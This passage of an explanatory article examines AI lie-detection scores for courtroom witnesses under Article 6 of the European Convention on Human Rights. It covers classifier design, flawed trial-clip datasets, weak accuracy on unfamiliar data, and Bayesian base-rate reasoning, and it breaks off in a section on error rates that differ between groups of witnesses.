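# AI Lie Detection of Courtroom Witnesses and the Judge's Duty to Decide Independently under the European Convention on Human Rights

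## What is an AI lie detector, and how could its score reach a judge?

An AI lie detector is software that estimates whether a person is lying from their words or from signs such as facial movement, eye movement and tone of voice. Its best-known forerunner is the polygraph, a 1920s machine that records blood pressure, breathing and perspiration through sensors on the body. Developers train many of the newer systems on recorded lies and truthful accounts, and some of these systems need only a camera or a transcript. *The emergence of “truth machines”* (Oravec, 2022) describes EyeDetect, which rates truthfulness from eye movements during a 30-minute test, and other products that search video for "micro-expressions", small facial changes supposedly outside the speaker's control. When such an estimate reaches a court, the judge must still decide whether to believe the witness. In Europe, that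 decision must meet the fair-trial standard in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe.

In a hypothetical case, a driver stands trial for running a red light and injuring a cyclist. His passenger testifies that the light was green. The prosecutor then produces a report from software that analysed her statement and rated it as probably deceptive. The report gives the judge a rating of the witness's statement but no new evidence about the crash.

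The rating is a credibility score, a number or label that software produces to express how likely a statement or its speaker is to be deceptive. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 373 people saw scores from an invented classifier. It rated written accounts, some of them about car accidents, from −50 to +50. Negative numbers meant deception and positive ones truthfulness. The distance from zero showed the model's confidence, so −34 fell in the band "confident" and −6 in the band "indecisive". One group of participants learned that the model was right 54% of the time overall, and the other that it was right 89% of the time. If the passenger's score is −34, the judge cannot tell from the number alone which of these accuracy rates the model has.

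Even a reliable score of −34 would indicate only that the passenger was being deceptive, which depends on what she believed, and not what colour the light was. She may have been looking at her phone and made up her memory of a green light to help a friend, when the light was in fact green.

Honest witnesses can be wrong. Lord Pearce, dissenting in the House of Lords in *Onassis and Calogeropoulos v Vergottis* (1968), divided credibility into several questions: whether the witness is a truthful person, whether they are telling the truth on this issue, whether they registered the event correctly, whether they have remembered it correctly, and whether wishful thinking or too much talk with others has since altered the recollection. Even a perfect lie detector bears only on the questions about honesty. If the passenger saw the signal for the next lane and sincerely took it for her own, a perfect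 detector would clear her, but her evidence would still be false.

A lie also doesn't settle whether the accused is guilty. English courts take particular care over this when the accused is the one who lied. In R v Goodway (1993, reported in The Independent), the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal against a murder conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about lies the accused admitted telling the police. Jurors may count such a lie towards guilt only if it was deliberate, related to a material issue and had no innocent motive. People also lie out of shame or to bolster a just case, as the passenger might do for an innocent driver.

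Testimony can also be partly true. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, jurors may believe everything a witness says, part of it, or none of it. The lies in the accounts that Loconte and colleagues used were embedded in otherwise truthful stories, yet each account had a single number.

### How judges ordinarily decide whom to believe

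The credibility assessment is the judge's own decision on whether, and how far, to believe a witness. *Judging people* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) reproduces five tests for it proposed by Lord Bingham, a former Lord Chief Justice of England. The first four are how well the evidence fits what the parties agree on or what other evidence clearly shows, whether it is internally consistent, whether it matches what the witness has said on other occasions, and how credible the witness is on matters outside the dispute. The fifth is demeanour, meaning how the witness looks, sounds and behaves while testifying. In a 2020 judgment quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents*, Mr Justice Warby treated the order as a ranking, with fit to the established facts as the primary method and demeanour "last, and least of all".

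Bano's *Weighed in the Balance*, a training article for tribunal judges from about 2005, adds two practical questions: how well placed the witness was to observe, and whether the witness has an interest in the outcome. For the passenger, a judge would ask where she was looking, whether she told the police the same thing on the day, what she stands to lose if her friend goes to prison, and whether camera footage or another driver supports her account.

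An example in Bano shows how far these methods can depart from an impression of lying. An elderly woman was drawing a pension as the widow of a merchant seaman. In a fraud interview she gave an evasive and very confused account of her family, so officials found that she had never married him and stopped the pension. Taken alone, the interview justified that. But she had earlier correctly named his first and last ships and the Welsh town where he had lived, which appeared in national insurance records she had never seen. Her confusion turned out to have explanations unconnected with her identity. The records changed the picture of her honesty in a way that studying how she spoke more closely could not have.

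A lie detector's score would have been of limited use here. Software that analyses the face, eyes or voice measures a form of demeanour, the weakest item on Bingham's list. Legal Futures' *Leggatt* reports a lecture in which the British judge Lord Leggatt said that people's impressions of truthfulness are barely more accurate than chance. Software that analyses a transcript comes closer to testing internal consistency. Neither kind, in the forms described by Oravec and by Loconte and colleagues, compares the statement with a ship's papers. Demeanour still has some standing in law, partly because a trial judge can observe it and an appeal court cannot. Slaw's *Using Artificial Intelligence for Demeanour Evidence* cites R v Belnavis, in which the Supreme Court of Canada said appeal courts should respect a trial judge's findings partly because even a complete transcript leaves out the tone of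 the answers.

In continental Europe, the judge's freedom to weigh all this is called free evaluation of evidence. *«Intime Conviction» in Germany* (Ambos, 2023) contrasts it with the system it replaced, legal proof, in which fixed rules determined what counted as proof. Emperor Charles V's criminal code of 1532, for example, had a two-witness rule for convictions. Revolutionary France broke with such rules in 1791. Today a German criminal court decides by its "free conviction", drawn from the whole trial, and a French one by its *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. Appeal courts limit this freedom by holding trial judges to logic and common experience and expecting reasons that other people can follow. Juries have the same freedom in judging witnesses, but they are laypeople who act under a judge's instructions and traditionally give no reasons.

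A rule obliging courts to disbelieve anyone who scored below −30 would bring back legal proof in a new form. Ambos recounts an objection from the 1840s that would apply directly to such a rule. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny argued that certainty about a fact rests on too many elements peculiar to the individual case for any general rule to capture. But free evaluation protects the passenger less than this suggests, because a judge who may weigh everything may also weigh a score unless a specific rule prevents it.

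### Three routes into court

The passenger's score could have reached the judge by more than one route, and the route determines who chose the software and who saw the result first.

The prosecution or the defence can submit the score as **expert evidence**. That side, or its expert, chooses the tool, sees the result first and decides whether to file it. If a lawyer tries four tools and files only the one favourable report, the judge does not learn about the other three. *Unpacking AI Evidence* (Ligeti, 2024) contrasts the UK and the US, where detailed rules make the judge a gatekeeper over what the fact-finder sees, with France, Germany and the Netherlands, where the law concentrates on how investigators obtain evidence and there are fewer rules on admitting it. In those three countries, the parties are likely to end up arguing about how much weight the score deserves. Gatekeeping also protects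 less when there is no jury, because the judge who excludes the score has already read it.

**A police or prosecution product in the file.** Months before the trial, the police run the passenger's interview through software that their force has bought. Officers see the score first. If it goes into the file, a judge who prepares from the file reads it before the passenger has spoken in court, and the defence sees it when it gets access to the file. Products of this sort appear in the EU AI Act's list of "high-risk" systems, which Gless (2026) quotes in *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*. The list includes polygraphs and similar tools for law enforcement, and software for evaluating the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. A score can also shape a case without becoming evidence, for instance if detectives press one witness and drop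 another because of it. Ligeti counts this "leads only" use among the hidden impacts of AI evidence.

**The court may run the tool itself.** A court administration or justice ministry buys the software, and the judge consults it during or after the testimony. The parties learn the result only if the court tells them. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts, which seems to cover a judge's credibility tool. French criminal procedure already poses an obstacle to a judge's private use of such a tool. Under Article 427 of the code, which Ambos quotes, judges may base a decision only on evidence presented in the proceedings and debated by the parties before them.

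The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Oravec noted that some courts had accepted EyeDetect results, though many judges were reluctant. Loconte and colleagues' later statement that computational credibility tools have no real-life application yet is therefore too sweeping. Gless reports that national courts generally tend to admit AI-generated evidence without much scrutiny of its validity or reliability. That observation covers many kinds of AI evidence, from facial recognition to DNA software, and courts may well be more suspicious of lie detectors.

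### Following the score, wholly or in part

Deference means adopting another's conclusion without testing it. In the passenger's case, the judge would disbelieve her only because the software rated her as deceptive. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information conflicts with it. The judge would show this bias if he or she relied on the score of −34 despite dashcam footage of a green light.

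Judges might defer to the score because of automation bias, to save time, or to protect themselves. Council of Europe guidance warns that judges may feel compelled to follow AI recommendations because of the technology's perceived superiority, particularly where they depend on a popular vote to stay in office or risk personal liability for their decisions.

A score can also influence a judge who does not adopt it. Through anchoring, the judge may start from −34, adjust for the other evidence, and stop too soon. The judge may also look for confirmation of the score and, after reading the report, hear evasion in a pause that would otherwise have seemed like nerves. In both cases the judge has weighed the evidence and could sincerely deny having deferred to the score, so these effects are harder to detect from outside than outright adoption.

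Researchers make a similar distinction when they design experiments. In earlier work that Loconte and colleagues summarise, people could either overrule the software's verdict completely or only adjust it within set limits. People do not always defer to the software. In Loconte and colleagues' own experiment, participants departed from the model more often as its stated confidence rose, especially when it predicted a lie. These participants were members of the public recruited online, and they were not deciding a trial.

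### Article 6 and the Strasbourg Court

The first paragraph of Article 6 applies to disputes over civil rights and obligations as well as to criminal charges. It gives everyone the right to a "fair and public hearing within a reasonable time", held by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law", and it requires courts to pronounce their judgments publicly. The second paragraph presumes a person facing a criminal charge innocent until proved guilty according to law. The third lists minimum rights for the accused:

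- prompt and detailed information about the accusation, in a language the accused understands;
- adequate time and facilities to prepare a defence;
- a defence in person or through a lawyer, free of charge where the accused cannot pay and justice requires it;
- the chance to examine prosecution witnesses, and to call defence witnesses on the same conditions;
- a free interpreter where needed.

The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) hears complaints that a state has breached the Convention. It would not retry the driver or decide whether his passenger lied. According to the *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a non-binding summary of the criminal case law by the Court's Registry, Article 6 contains no rules on the admissibility of evidence as such, which is a matter for national law. The Court therefore does not normally decide whether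 a type of evidence is acceptable in principle. Statements obtained through torture or other ill-treatment are an exception, because using them makes a criminal trial automatically unfair. Otherwise the Court asks whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, including how the authorities obtained the evidence.

In making that judgment, the Court looks at whether the accused could challenge the evidence and oppose its use, whether its quality or origin casts doubt on its reliability, whether the national courts properly examined the objections and gave adequate reasons, and whether the evidence was decisive for the outcome. Very strong evidence that carries no risk of unreliability needs less support from other material. If the judge in the driver's case mentioned the score of −34 once, after explaining that two cameras contradict the passenger, a complaint about the score would be weak.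 It would be much stronger if the score were the only ground for disbelieving the only defence witness and the court had brushed aside a request to know how the software worked.

The approach is flexible, so it gives national judges little certainty in advance. Defects that the Court would tolerate individually can together amount to a breach. The requirements are stricter in criminal cases than in civil ones. New technology does not change the test. In Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (2023), the Court accepted that electronic evidence raises distinct reliability problems, but it declined to apply Article 6 more strictly or more leniently for that reason.

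None of the three newest judgments on the European Court of Human Rights' case-law page, *Article 6 Criminal*, concerns a credibility score; the latest is dated 3 November 2026. The Convention has no provision specifically for AI-generated evidence, so Gless relies on its general guarantees, such as the right to examine witnesses. Gless cautions that the Court's case-by-case method leaves states wide discretion in how they protect these guarantees.

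## How does the software turn testimony into a score?

The software behind a credibility score is usually a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new items into categories. Developers collect recordings or transcripts of people speaking and label each one "lie" or "truth". They turn each statement into features, which are measurements such as how often the speaker said "no" or whether she frowned, though many newer systems learn their own features from raw video, sound or text. A training procedure searches for combinations of features that separate the two groups. When the police submit the passenger's interview, the software measures the same features and calculates a score, often between 0 and 1, for how closely her statement resembles the examples labelled "lie".

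A score of 0.84 doesn't mean there is an 84% chance that the passenger lied, even though it looks like a probability. One reason is that developers often train the software on collections in which about half the statements are lies, and the share among real witnesses may be very different.

### Who sets the threshold?

The score becomes a verdict of "deceptive" only once someone has chosen a threshold. Developers usually supply a default, often the midpoint, and a police force or court that buys the tool may be able to change it. Suppose that an imaginary tool scores 100 lies and 100 truthful statements:

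| Lowest score that counts as a lie | Lies missed | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 |

The software labels the passenger, who scored 0.6, deceptive under the first two settings and truthful under the third. A lower threshold catches more lies but produces more false accusations, which are truthful statements marked as deceptive. Nobody can tell from the data which error is worse. A border agency might accept many false accusations if they lead only to a few extra questions, but a criminal court that wrongly disbelieves a defence witness may convict an innocent person.

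Readers cannot see this choice from a single accuracy figure. The three settings in the table are right 72.5%, 75% and 67.5% of the time, but they differ greatly in how many truthful people they misjudge. Reporting the two errors separately is more useful, and the developers of iBorderCtrl, a tool for screening travellers, did so. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tool correctly identified 73.7% of lies and 75.6% of truthful answers. It therefore missed about 26% of lies and wrongly classed about 24% of truthful answers as lies. Its training data came from 32 people acting as travellers.

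### What the software measures

All these systems are based on the assumption that lying changes something in the speaker and that a recording captures the change. Systems that analyse the face are usually based on the idea that a liar suppresses an emotion, such as fear, which then shows in a micro-expression. Dinges and colleagues point out that micro-expressions last less than half a second, are rare, and also occur in people who are telling the truth. In their earlier experiments, software trained to recognise micro-expressions did no better than guessing on a database it had not been trained on. They advise against using micro-expressions to detect lies until better data exist. Their own system uses ordinary expressions, head position and gaze, partly because of a theory that people who feel guilty avoid eye contact.

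Voice analysis is based on the assumption that stress raises a speaker's pitch, or that making up an answer takes effort and causes pauses. Text analysis is based on the assumption that liars are vaguer, refer to themselves less and use more negative words. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, can judge a transcript without anyone choosing such features in advance, though it may rely on similar cues. Eye trackers are used to look for wider pupils, and heat cameras for increased blood flow in the face. The studies of these two methods that Dinges and colleagues summarise are small. One measured the pupils of children playing a game, and another took thermal images of ten people.

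None of these signs is specific to lying. A truthful passenger may be frightened of the courtroom, and remembering a junction she passed through eight months ago takes effort.

### A dataset of real trials

Much of the early research used volunteers who lied on instruction and had little to lose. For *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (2015), Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues wanted to study lies with real consequences, so they collected 121 video clips of 56 people, mainly defendants and witnesses in public trials. The clips last 28 seconds on average. The researchers labelled 61 as deceptive and 60 as truthful.

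The labels for the clips came largely from trial outcomes. After a guilty verdict, clips of the defendant counted as lies and clips of witnesses in the same trial counted as truths. Testimony in favour of a guilty suspect counted as deceptive. Testimony that the police had verified counted as truthful, as did statements by people the courts later exonerated.

Human annotators then did most of the video analysis. They recorded the main expression or movement in each clip under nine headings, including eyebrows, gaze and hands, which produced 40 yes-or-no features. Two annotators who labelled the same 56 clips agreed 75% of the time on average, but only 55% on gaze. The researchers also counted the more frequent words and word pairs in the transcripts.

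The researchers trained the system on 120 of the 121 clips, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every clip. A decision tree, which works through yes-or-no questions about the features, was right 75.2% of the time using all the features and 60.3% using words alone. The paper summarises its results as 60 to 75%. Three people who watched the full clips were right 54% to 60% of the time.

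Accuracy varied a lot with the method. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was right only 50.4% of the time with the full set of features, no better than calling every clip a lie. The sample was also small. The decision tree's 75.2% is 91 clips out of 121, and even if every clip were independent of the others, the margin of error would run from about 67% to 82%.

### From hand-coded gestures to automatic video analysis

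Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Deception Detection in Videos*, automated the watching. They kept 104 of the clips, leaving out those with major scene changes or editing, and built four classifiers. One tracked small movements across video frames. Another estimated five facial and head movements, such as frowning and raised eyebrows, and the other two analysed the voice and the transcript. The final score was a weighted average:

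final score = *a* × movement + *b* × expressions + *c* × voice + *d* × words

The weights *a* to *d* add up to 1, and the researchers chose the values that worked best in testing. They called the expressions micro-expressions but labelled them in four-second segments, so ordinary frowns would have counted too.

The system's AUC ("area under the curve"), a measure of how well it ranks lies above truths, was 0.877. AUC is usually the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues define it slightly differently, using a curve that shows what share of the flagged clips are labeled "lie" as the system flags more clips. Random scores would get about 0.52 by that measure on their clips. An AUC of 0.877 does not mean that the system was right 87.7% of the time under either definition.

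For comparison, the pooled votes of ten online viewers per clip had an AUC of 0.810. The 0.877 was the best result among seven types of classifier. The other six ranged from 0.778 to 0.848 with the same inputs.

### Recent systems on the same clips

Researchers still use these clips. *SVC 2026* (2026) describes a deception detection competition that includes them in its training data, and *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) uses the transcripts to test four language models.

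In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the full set. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only a transcript and some labelled examples, was right 79.6% of the time. Two multimodal models, which can process video as well as text, scored 51% and 52% from the images alone without special training. A much simpler neural network trained on the clips scored highest, at 83.5%, using video, sound and words together. Miah and colleagues think the multimodal models missed quick movements, partly because they process too few frames per second.

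*DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figure, 87.8%, for a multimodal model trained specifically to detect lies. The paper doesn't say whether other clips of the same speaker were kept out of the training data. An older system called PECL scores 80.2% on the trial clips in Miah and colleagues' paper but 71.0% in *DecepGPT*, so test design clearly matters. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, so its result is not an upper limit for language models. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 52% and 62% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but on three other collections.

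### What a verdict says about a sentence

Suppose the court convicts the driver and a researcher adds his passenger's testimony to the dataset. Under the 2015 rules, it would count as a lie because it favoured a guilty suspect. But she might have been honestly mistaken about the light, or even right about it if the conviction was wrong.

A guilty verdict means the court found the offence proved, not that everything the defendant said was false. In one clip labelled deceptive, a man denies any part in a woman's disappearance and then describes phoning someone to admit he was married. The second statement may well be true. An acquittal may mean only that the prosecution failed to prove its case. The exonerated speakers are the clearest example of the problem, because a researcher who labelled their denials right after their convictions would have called them lies.

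In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (2022), Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, acknowledge that it is hard to be certain about every clip. They labelled each person instead, assuming that the trial outcome was correct. A system that relied partly on hand-coded features classified 83.1% of 59 people correctly, and a fully automatic one 72.9%. The paper gives the human average as 71.8%, but all its human scores are multiples of one-thirteenth, which suggests that they cover 13 people rather than 59.

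Labelling by person fits the data better, but the model then predicts verdicts. The words that Şen and colleagues found most typical of deceptive speakers support this reading. "Not" came first and "no" was also high on the list, while truthful speakers more often used storytelling words such as "then" and "started". The researchers attribute the negations to deceptive speakers denying accusations, but innocent defendants deny accusations too. A model trained on these clips may partly be separating defendants from witnesses, and the passenger's "No, it wasn't red" would count against her.

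The labels carry some information, because courts convict after hearing far more evidence than a 28-second clip contains, and many convicted defendants who denied the crime were surely lying. Random errors in the labels would mostly make the model look worse than it is. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If juries tend to disbelieve people who seem cold or nervous, some of those people will be wrongly convicted, and the model will learn that coldness or nervousness indicates lying. Its score will then reflect the juries' prejudice, but will be presented to the judge as a measurement. *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026) still uses the trial clips, with labels based on trial outcomes, as a benchmark for legal lie detection.

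### Recognising the person or the room

In a small dataset, a model can also get the right answer without detecting anything about lying. Wu and colleagues noticed that the same person often appears only in lying clips or only in truthful ones. If one clip of a convicted defendant is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model may recognise her instead of detecting the lie. The 2015 test allowed this because it left out one clip at a time rather than all of one person's clips. When Wu and colleagues put all of each person's clips in either the training data or the test data, hand-coded expressions alone still reached an AUC of up to 0.83, so recognition doesn't fully explain the model's performance.

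Language models may have a similar shortcut. GPT-4o was right 71.7% of the time when Miah and colleagues gave it randomly chosen examples, and 79.6% when they gave it examples similar to the transcript being tested. The most similar transcript may come from the same speaker or trial. Many of the trials were also famous, so a model's training data may include news reports of the verdict.

Even when speakers are kept apart, a classifier can use their sex as a shortcut. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection* (2021), counted 76 clips of women and 45 of men, with 64.5% of the women's clips and 26.7% of the men's labelled as lies. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would be right for 68% of the clips, which is within the range reported in 2015. Mambreyan trained classifiers to recognise sex from the hand-coded expressions and then treated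 "female" as "lie". These classifiers scored 60 to 65%, compared with 72 to 78% for classifiers trained on the real labels, so sex may account for much of the performance, though not all of it in that comparison. Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* (2022), tried leading techniques on a dataset without this bias and found that they did no better than chance.

Recording conditions could have the same effect. The exonerated speakers' clips all come from the website of the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, and all are labelled "truth". A model could learn what that group's videos look like. *Is It PTSD or the Production?* (2026) reports the same problem in software meant to detect post-traumatic stress disorder from video. With the person removed, the background gave an AUC of 0.945, about the same as models that analysed the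 face.

With so few people, even the apparent signs of lying can reverse between analyses. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues reported in 2015 that truthful speakers blinked more often than deceptive ones, but Şen and colleagues found the opposite when they analysed the same collection with labels assigned by person.

### Why the score comes without a judge's reason

A judge might disbelieve the passenger because she told the police she was looking at her phone and now says she watched the light change. That reason connects her evidence to a fact in the case. She can answer it, for instance by explaining that she looked up when the car slowed down.

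A classifier's calculation contains no reasons for disbelieving a witness. In Wu and colleagues' system, one could list how much movement, expression, voice and words each contributed to the score, but a large contribution from the voice would not explain what was wrong with the witness's answer. Larger neural networks combine so many learned numbers that even their developers can't restate the calculation as an argument. Anyone can read a simpler model such as a decision tree, but a judge could hardly justify finding that a witness lied by writing that she pushed out her lips and did not raise her eyebrows.

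Developers often provide feature-importance rankings, which show how much the model relies on each input. One method removes a group of features and measures the loss of accuracy. When Pérez-Rosas and colleagues removed facial displays, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.5%. Another method shuffles the values of one feature between clips and measures how much worse the model performs. Both methods describe the model's behaviour across a whole dataset, so they don't explain why the passenger got her score. They also can't show that a feature has anything to do with lying.

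Dinges and colleagues found that their rankings changed with the type of classifier. The sideways angle of the head ranked highly for the trial clips, and the researchers suggest that guilty people may avoid eye contact. But the position of the camera and the questioner could produce the same pattern, so the ranking alone doesn't show that guilty people avoid eye contact.

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, which look much more like a judge's reasons. In Miah and colleagues' main tests of these explanations, the model gave its label first and its justification afterwards, so the justification was not a record of how it had reached the label. Asking for a justification also made every language model tested less accurate on the trial clips. The justifications often cited vagueness, missing detail or filler words such as "um", and in one case a model called a truthful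 statement deceptive because of hesitation.

Newer systems are trained directly to give better explanations. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft descriptions of cues and reasoning, had people correct them, and trained their model to produce similar reports. Zhang and colleagues reward their model for a correct label and for describing evidence that resembles a reference text. Such reports are useful because a lawyer can check the video for the cues they describe, such as the passenger looking away. Huang and colleagues' audit includes a category for cues that never appeared in the video. Even if the passenger did look away, a correct description of her demeanour doesn't show that she was lying, since she may have been looking at the clock.

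## How much does a score prove about one witness?

The passenger isn't in any developer's dataset, so how much her score proves depends partly on how often the software is right about new people describing new events. It also depends on how likely it was, before anyone ran the software, that she was lying.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The largest body of evidence concerns text. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 models that classify written or transcribed statements. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to assume that half the statements are lies. Models did about 4.7 percentage points worse on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and researchers had tested only about a quarter of the models in the wider review this way. The review also cites models that could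 detect lies about opinions but did no better than chance on lies about intentions.

The 74.4% figure is a poor guide to courtrooms for other reasons too. About 42% of the research reports dealt with fake reviews, and only 12% used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. Accuracy was 18.5 points lower on data from in-person experiments than on data from online ones, perhaps because the in-person datasets are smaller. Large language models did about one point worse than simpler statistical models, but researchers had mostly prompted the language models without training them for the task. The literature searches ended in March 2025, so the newest models are missing.

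Systems that analyse video and sound are less accurate to begin with. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on three collections of recordings: clips from a game show, people describing pictures, and people describing someone they liked or disliked. It scored between 61% and 70% when trained and tested on the same collection. When trained on two collections and tested on the third, it averaged 57.0%. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on their own system, which averaged 60.1%, while two older systems scored between 53% and 54%.

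The *SVC 2026* competition set 18 teams a similar task. The winners reached 71.4%, so transfer can clearly improve, but no other team got above 58%. The runner-up's 57.6% was unimpressive, because its system correctly identified so few items of one class that always choosing the other class would have scored at least 55.8%.

Software trained on lies told for fun may not detect lies told to keep a friend out of prison. Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022), in *Can lies be faked?*, trained a video classifier on 93 rounds of a talk-show game in which players describe a hidden object, honestly or not. When tested on 110 of the courtroom clips from the 2015 trial dataset, it was right 58.6% of the time. With so few clips, the margin of error runs from roughly 49% to 68%, so the classifier may have done no better than chance. A classifier trained on the trial clips and tested on the game was right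 only 44.1% of the time. The researchers consider the 58.6% result acceptable for training purposes, but a court could hardly rely on it.

Few tests use real testimony, and most of those use those same trial clips, with labels that depend on verdicts. High scores on the clips don't carry over to other material. When Miah and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o transcripts of laboratory participants describing acquaintances, its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 55.7%, even with labelled examples from that collection.

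*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were honest. Its best result was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends. The more than 19,000 "AI participants" described by Michigan State University (2025) were one model playing different personas, so they add less certainty than 19,000 human judges would. Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did little better on video in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though it isn't among the strongest models of late 2026 either.

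### Lies inside mostly true statements

A passenger who lies about the light will probably tell the truth about the road, the weather and where she was sitting. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, studied such lies by asking 1,042 people to write a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a car accident, and a deceptive version with a purpose, such as avoiding blame for the accident. The participants then marked the false parts, which on average made up about a third of the deceptive version.

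The best model trained on these accounts, a version of Meta's Llama 3, was right 64% of the time. It correctly identified 73% of the deceptive accounts but only 55% of the truthful ones, so it wrongly labelled nearly half of the truthful accounts as deceptive. Loconte and Kleinberg also tested a model from earlier research. Its accuracy fell from 79% on its own data to 56% on these accounts, and it identified only 35% of the deceptive ones. That drop of 23 points is far larger than the average drop of 4.7 in the meta-analysis.

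The people who wrote the accounts had little at stake beyond a chance of winning £50, and nobody questioned them, so results in court could be better or worse. But the accounts that Llama 3 classified correctly contained more lies on average than those it misclassified, and a witness who changes only the colour of a traffic light gives a model very little to detect.

### From accuracy to the chance that she lied

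Suppose a tool is right 67% of the time about both lies and truthful statements, which is generous for video software on unfamiliar data. It assesses 1,000 witnesses, of whom 200 are lying (a base rate of 20%). It flags 134 of the 200 liars as deceptive, but also 264 of the 800 honest witnesses (33%). Only 134 of the 398 witnesses it flags, or 34%, are lying.

If the passenger is one of those 398, and the court knows nothing else about her, she is more likely to be honest than lying. The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but there are four times as many honest witnesses as liars. If half of the 1,000 witnesses were lying, it would flag 335 liars and 165 honest people, so 67% of those flagged would be liars. At the 20% base rate, even a tool that was right 90% of the time would flag 80 honest witnesses along with 180 liars, so only 69% of those flagged would be lying.

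Dividing flagged liars by flagged honest witnesses separates what the tool contributes from what was true of the group already:

134 / 264 = (200 × 0.67) / (800 × 0.33) = (200 / 800) × (0.67 / 0.33)

The first fraction on the right is the odds of lying before the test, one to four. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the tool flags a lie than a truthful statement. Here it is about 2.03. The general rule, known as Bayes' rule in odds form, is:

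odds of lying after the flag = odds of lying before × likelihood ratio

In the example, 0.25 × 2.03 gives odds of about 0.51. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, and 0.51 / 1.51 is again 34%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

The ratio depends on both kinds of error, so a high detection rate can be worthless. According to Ground News' *How AI Personas Could Be Used to Detect Human Deception* (2025), the AI in Markowitz and Levine's research was right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, which means it also flagged 80.5% of the truthful statements as lies. A vendor could advertise such a tool as catching six lies in seven, even though its flag would hardly change the odds that a witness was lying.

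| Tool | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lie after a flag, 20% base rate | Same, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary tool, 67% right | 67% | 33% | 2.03 | 34% | 67% |
| Imaginary tool, 90% right | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 90% |
| Llama 3 in Loconte and Kleinberg | 73% | 45% | 1.62 | 29% | 62% |
| Earlier model in Loconte and Kleinberg | 35% | 24% | 1.46 | 27% | 59% |
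| AI judge reported by Ground News | 85.8% | 80.5% | 1.07 | 21% | 52% |

Language models aren't all biased in the same direction. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, an older study by Markowitz and Hancock, found that AI judged between 67% and 99% of statements to be true. A court would therefore need the error rates for both true statements and lies, measured with the exact model and instructions that produced the score.

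These ratios also give every flag the same weight, although a score of −34 should count for more than a score of −6. Working out how much more would require a developer to publish how often liars and honest people each score around −34.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

The 20% figure is invented. Researchers would need a representative sample of witnesses and a reliable way to find out which of them had lied to measure the real one. Verdicts are as unreliable for this purpose as they are for labelling training clips, and a successful lie usually leaves no record. Camara and colleagues cite research in which deception featured in 53% of exonerations in the United States between 1989 and 2012. But exonerations follow wrongful convictions, so they are weak evidence of how often witnesses lie in ordinary trials.

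The rate of lying in everyday life is also a doubtful guide to the rate among witnesses. Loconte and colleagues, in the paper on the invented classifier, describe a theory that people assume honesty by default because lying is rare and comes mostly from a few prolific liars. But witnesses are not a random sample of speakers. The parties call them because their evidence helps one side, and some have a strong motive to lie, although the risk of prosecution for perjury may discourage it.

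It is also unclear which group's share of liars to use. The passenger is a witness, a defence witness and a friend of the accused, and the share may differ between these groups. The share of individual answers that are lies would be different again, since someone may lie in only one answer out of fifty.

A judge could instead start from the other evidence about the passenger. If camera footage supports her and the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that she is lying, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 2.03 raises that to 18%. If she had already contradicted herself and the judge started at 60%, the same flag would raise it to 75%. The developer cannot supply either starting probability because it knows nothing about the footage or the contradiction.

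An accuracy of 67% therefore describes how the tool performed on a test set, not the chance that this witness lied. People can easily confuse the two because developers often test on balanced collections, and the figures match when half the statements are lies and the tool is equally good at recognising lies and truthful statements. Accuracy can also mislead when the collection is unbalanced. In Loconte and colleagues' meta-analysis, the predicted accuracy was 83.6% when 90% of the statements were of one kind, but always choosing that kind would be right 90% of the time.

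### Witnesses for whom the error rate may differ

An average likelihood ratio may be wrong for a particular witness. Suppose that the imaginary tool wrongly flags 50% of honest people who share some characteristic, instead of the usual 33%, but flags liars in that group at the usual rate. The likelihood ratio for the group is then 1.34, and if 20% of its members are lying, a flagged member has a 25% chance of lying.

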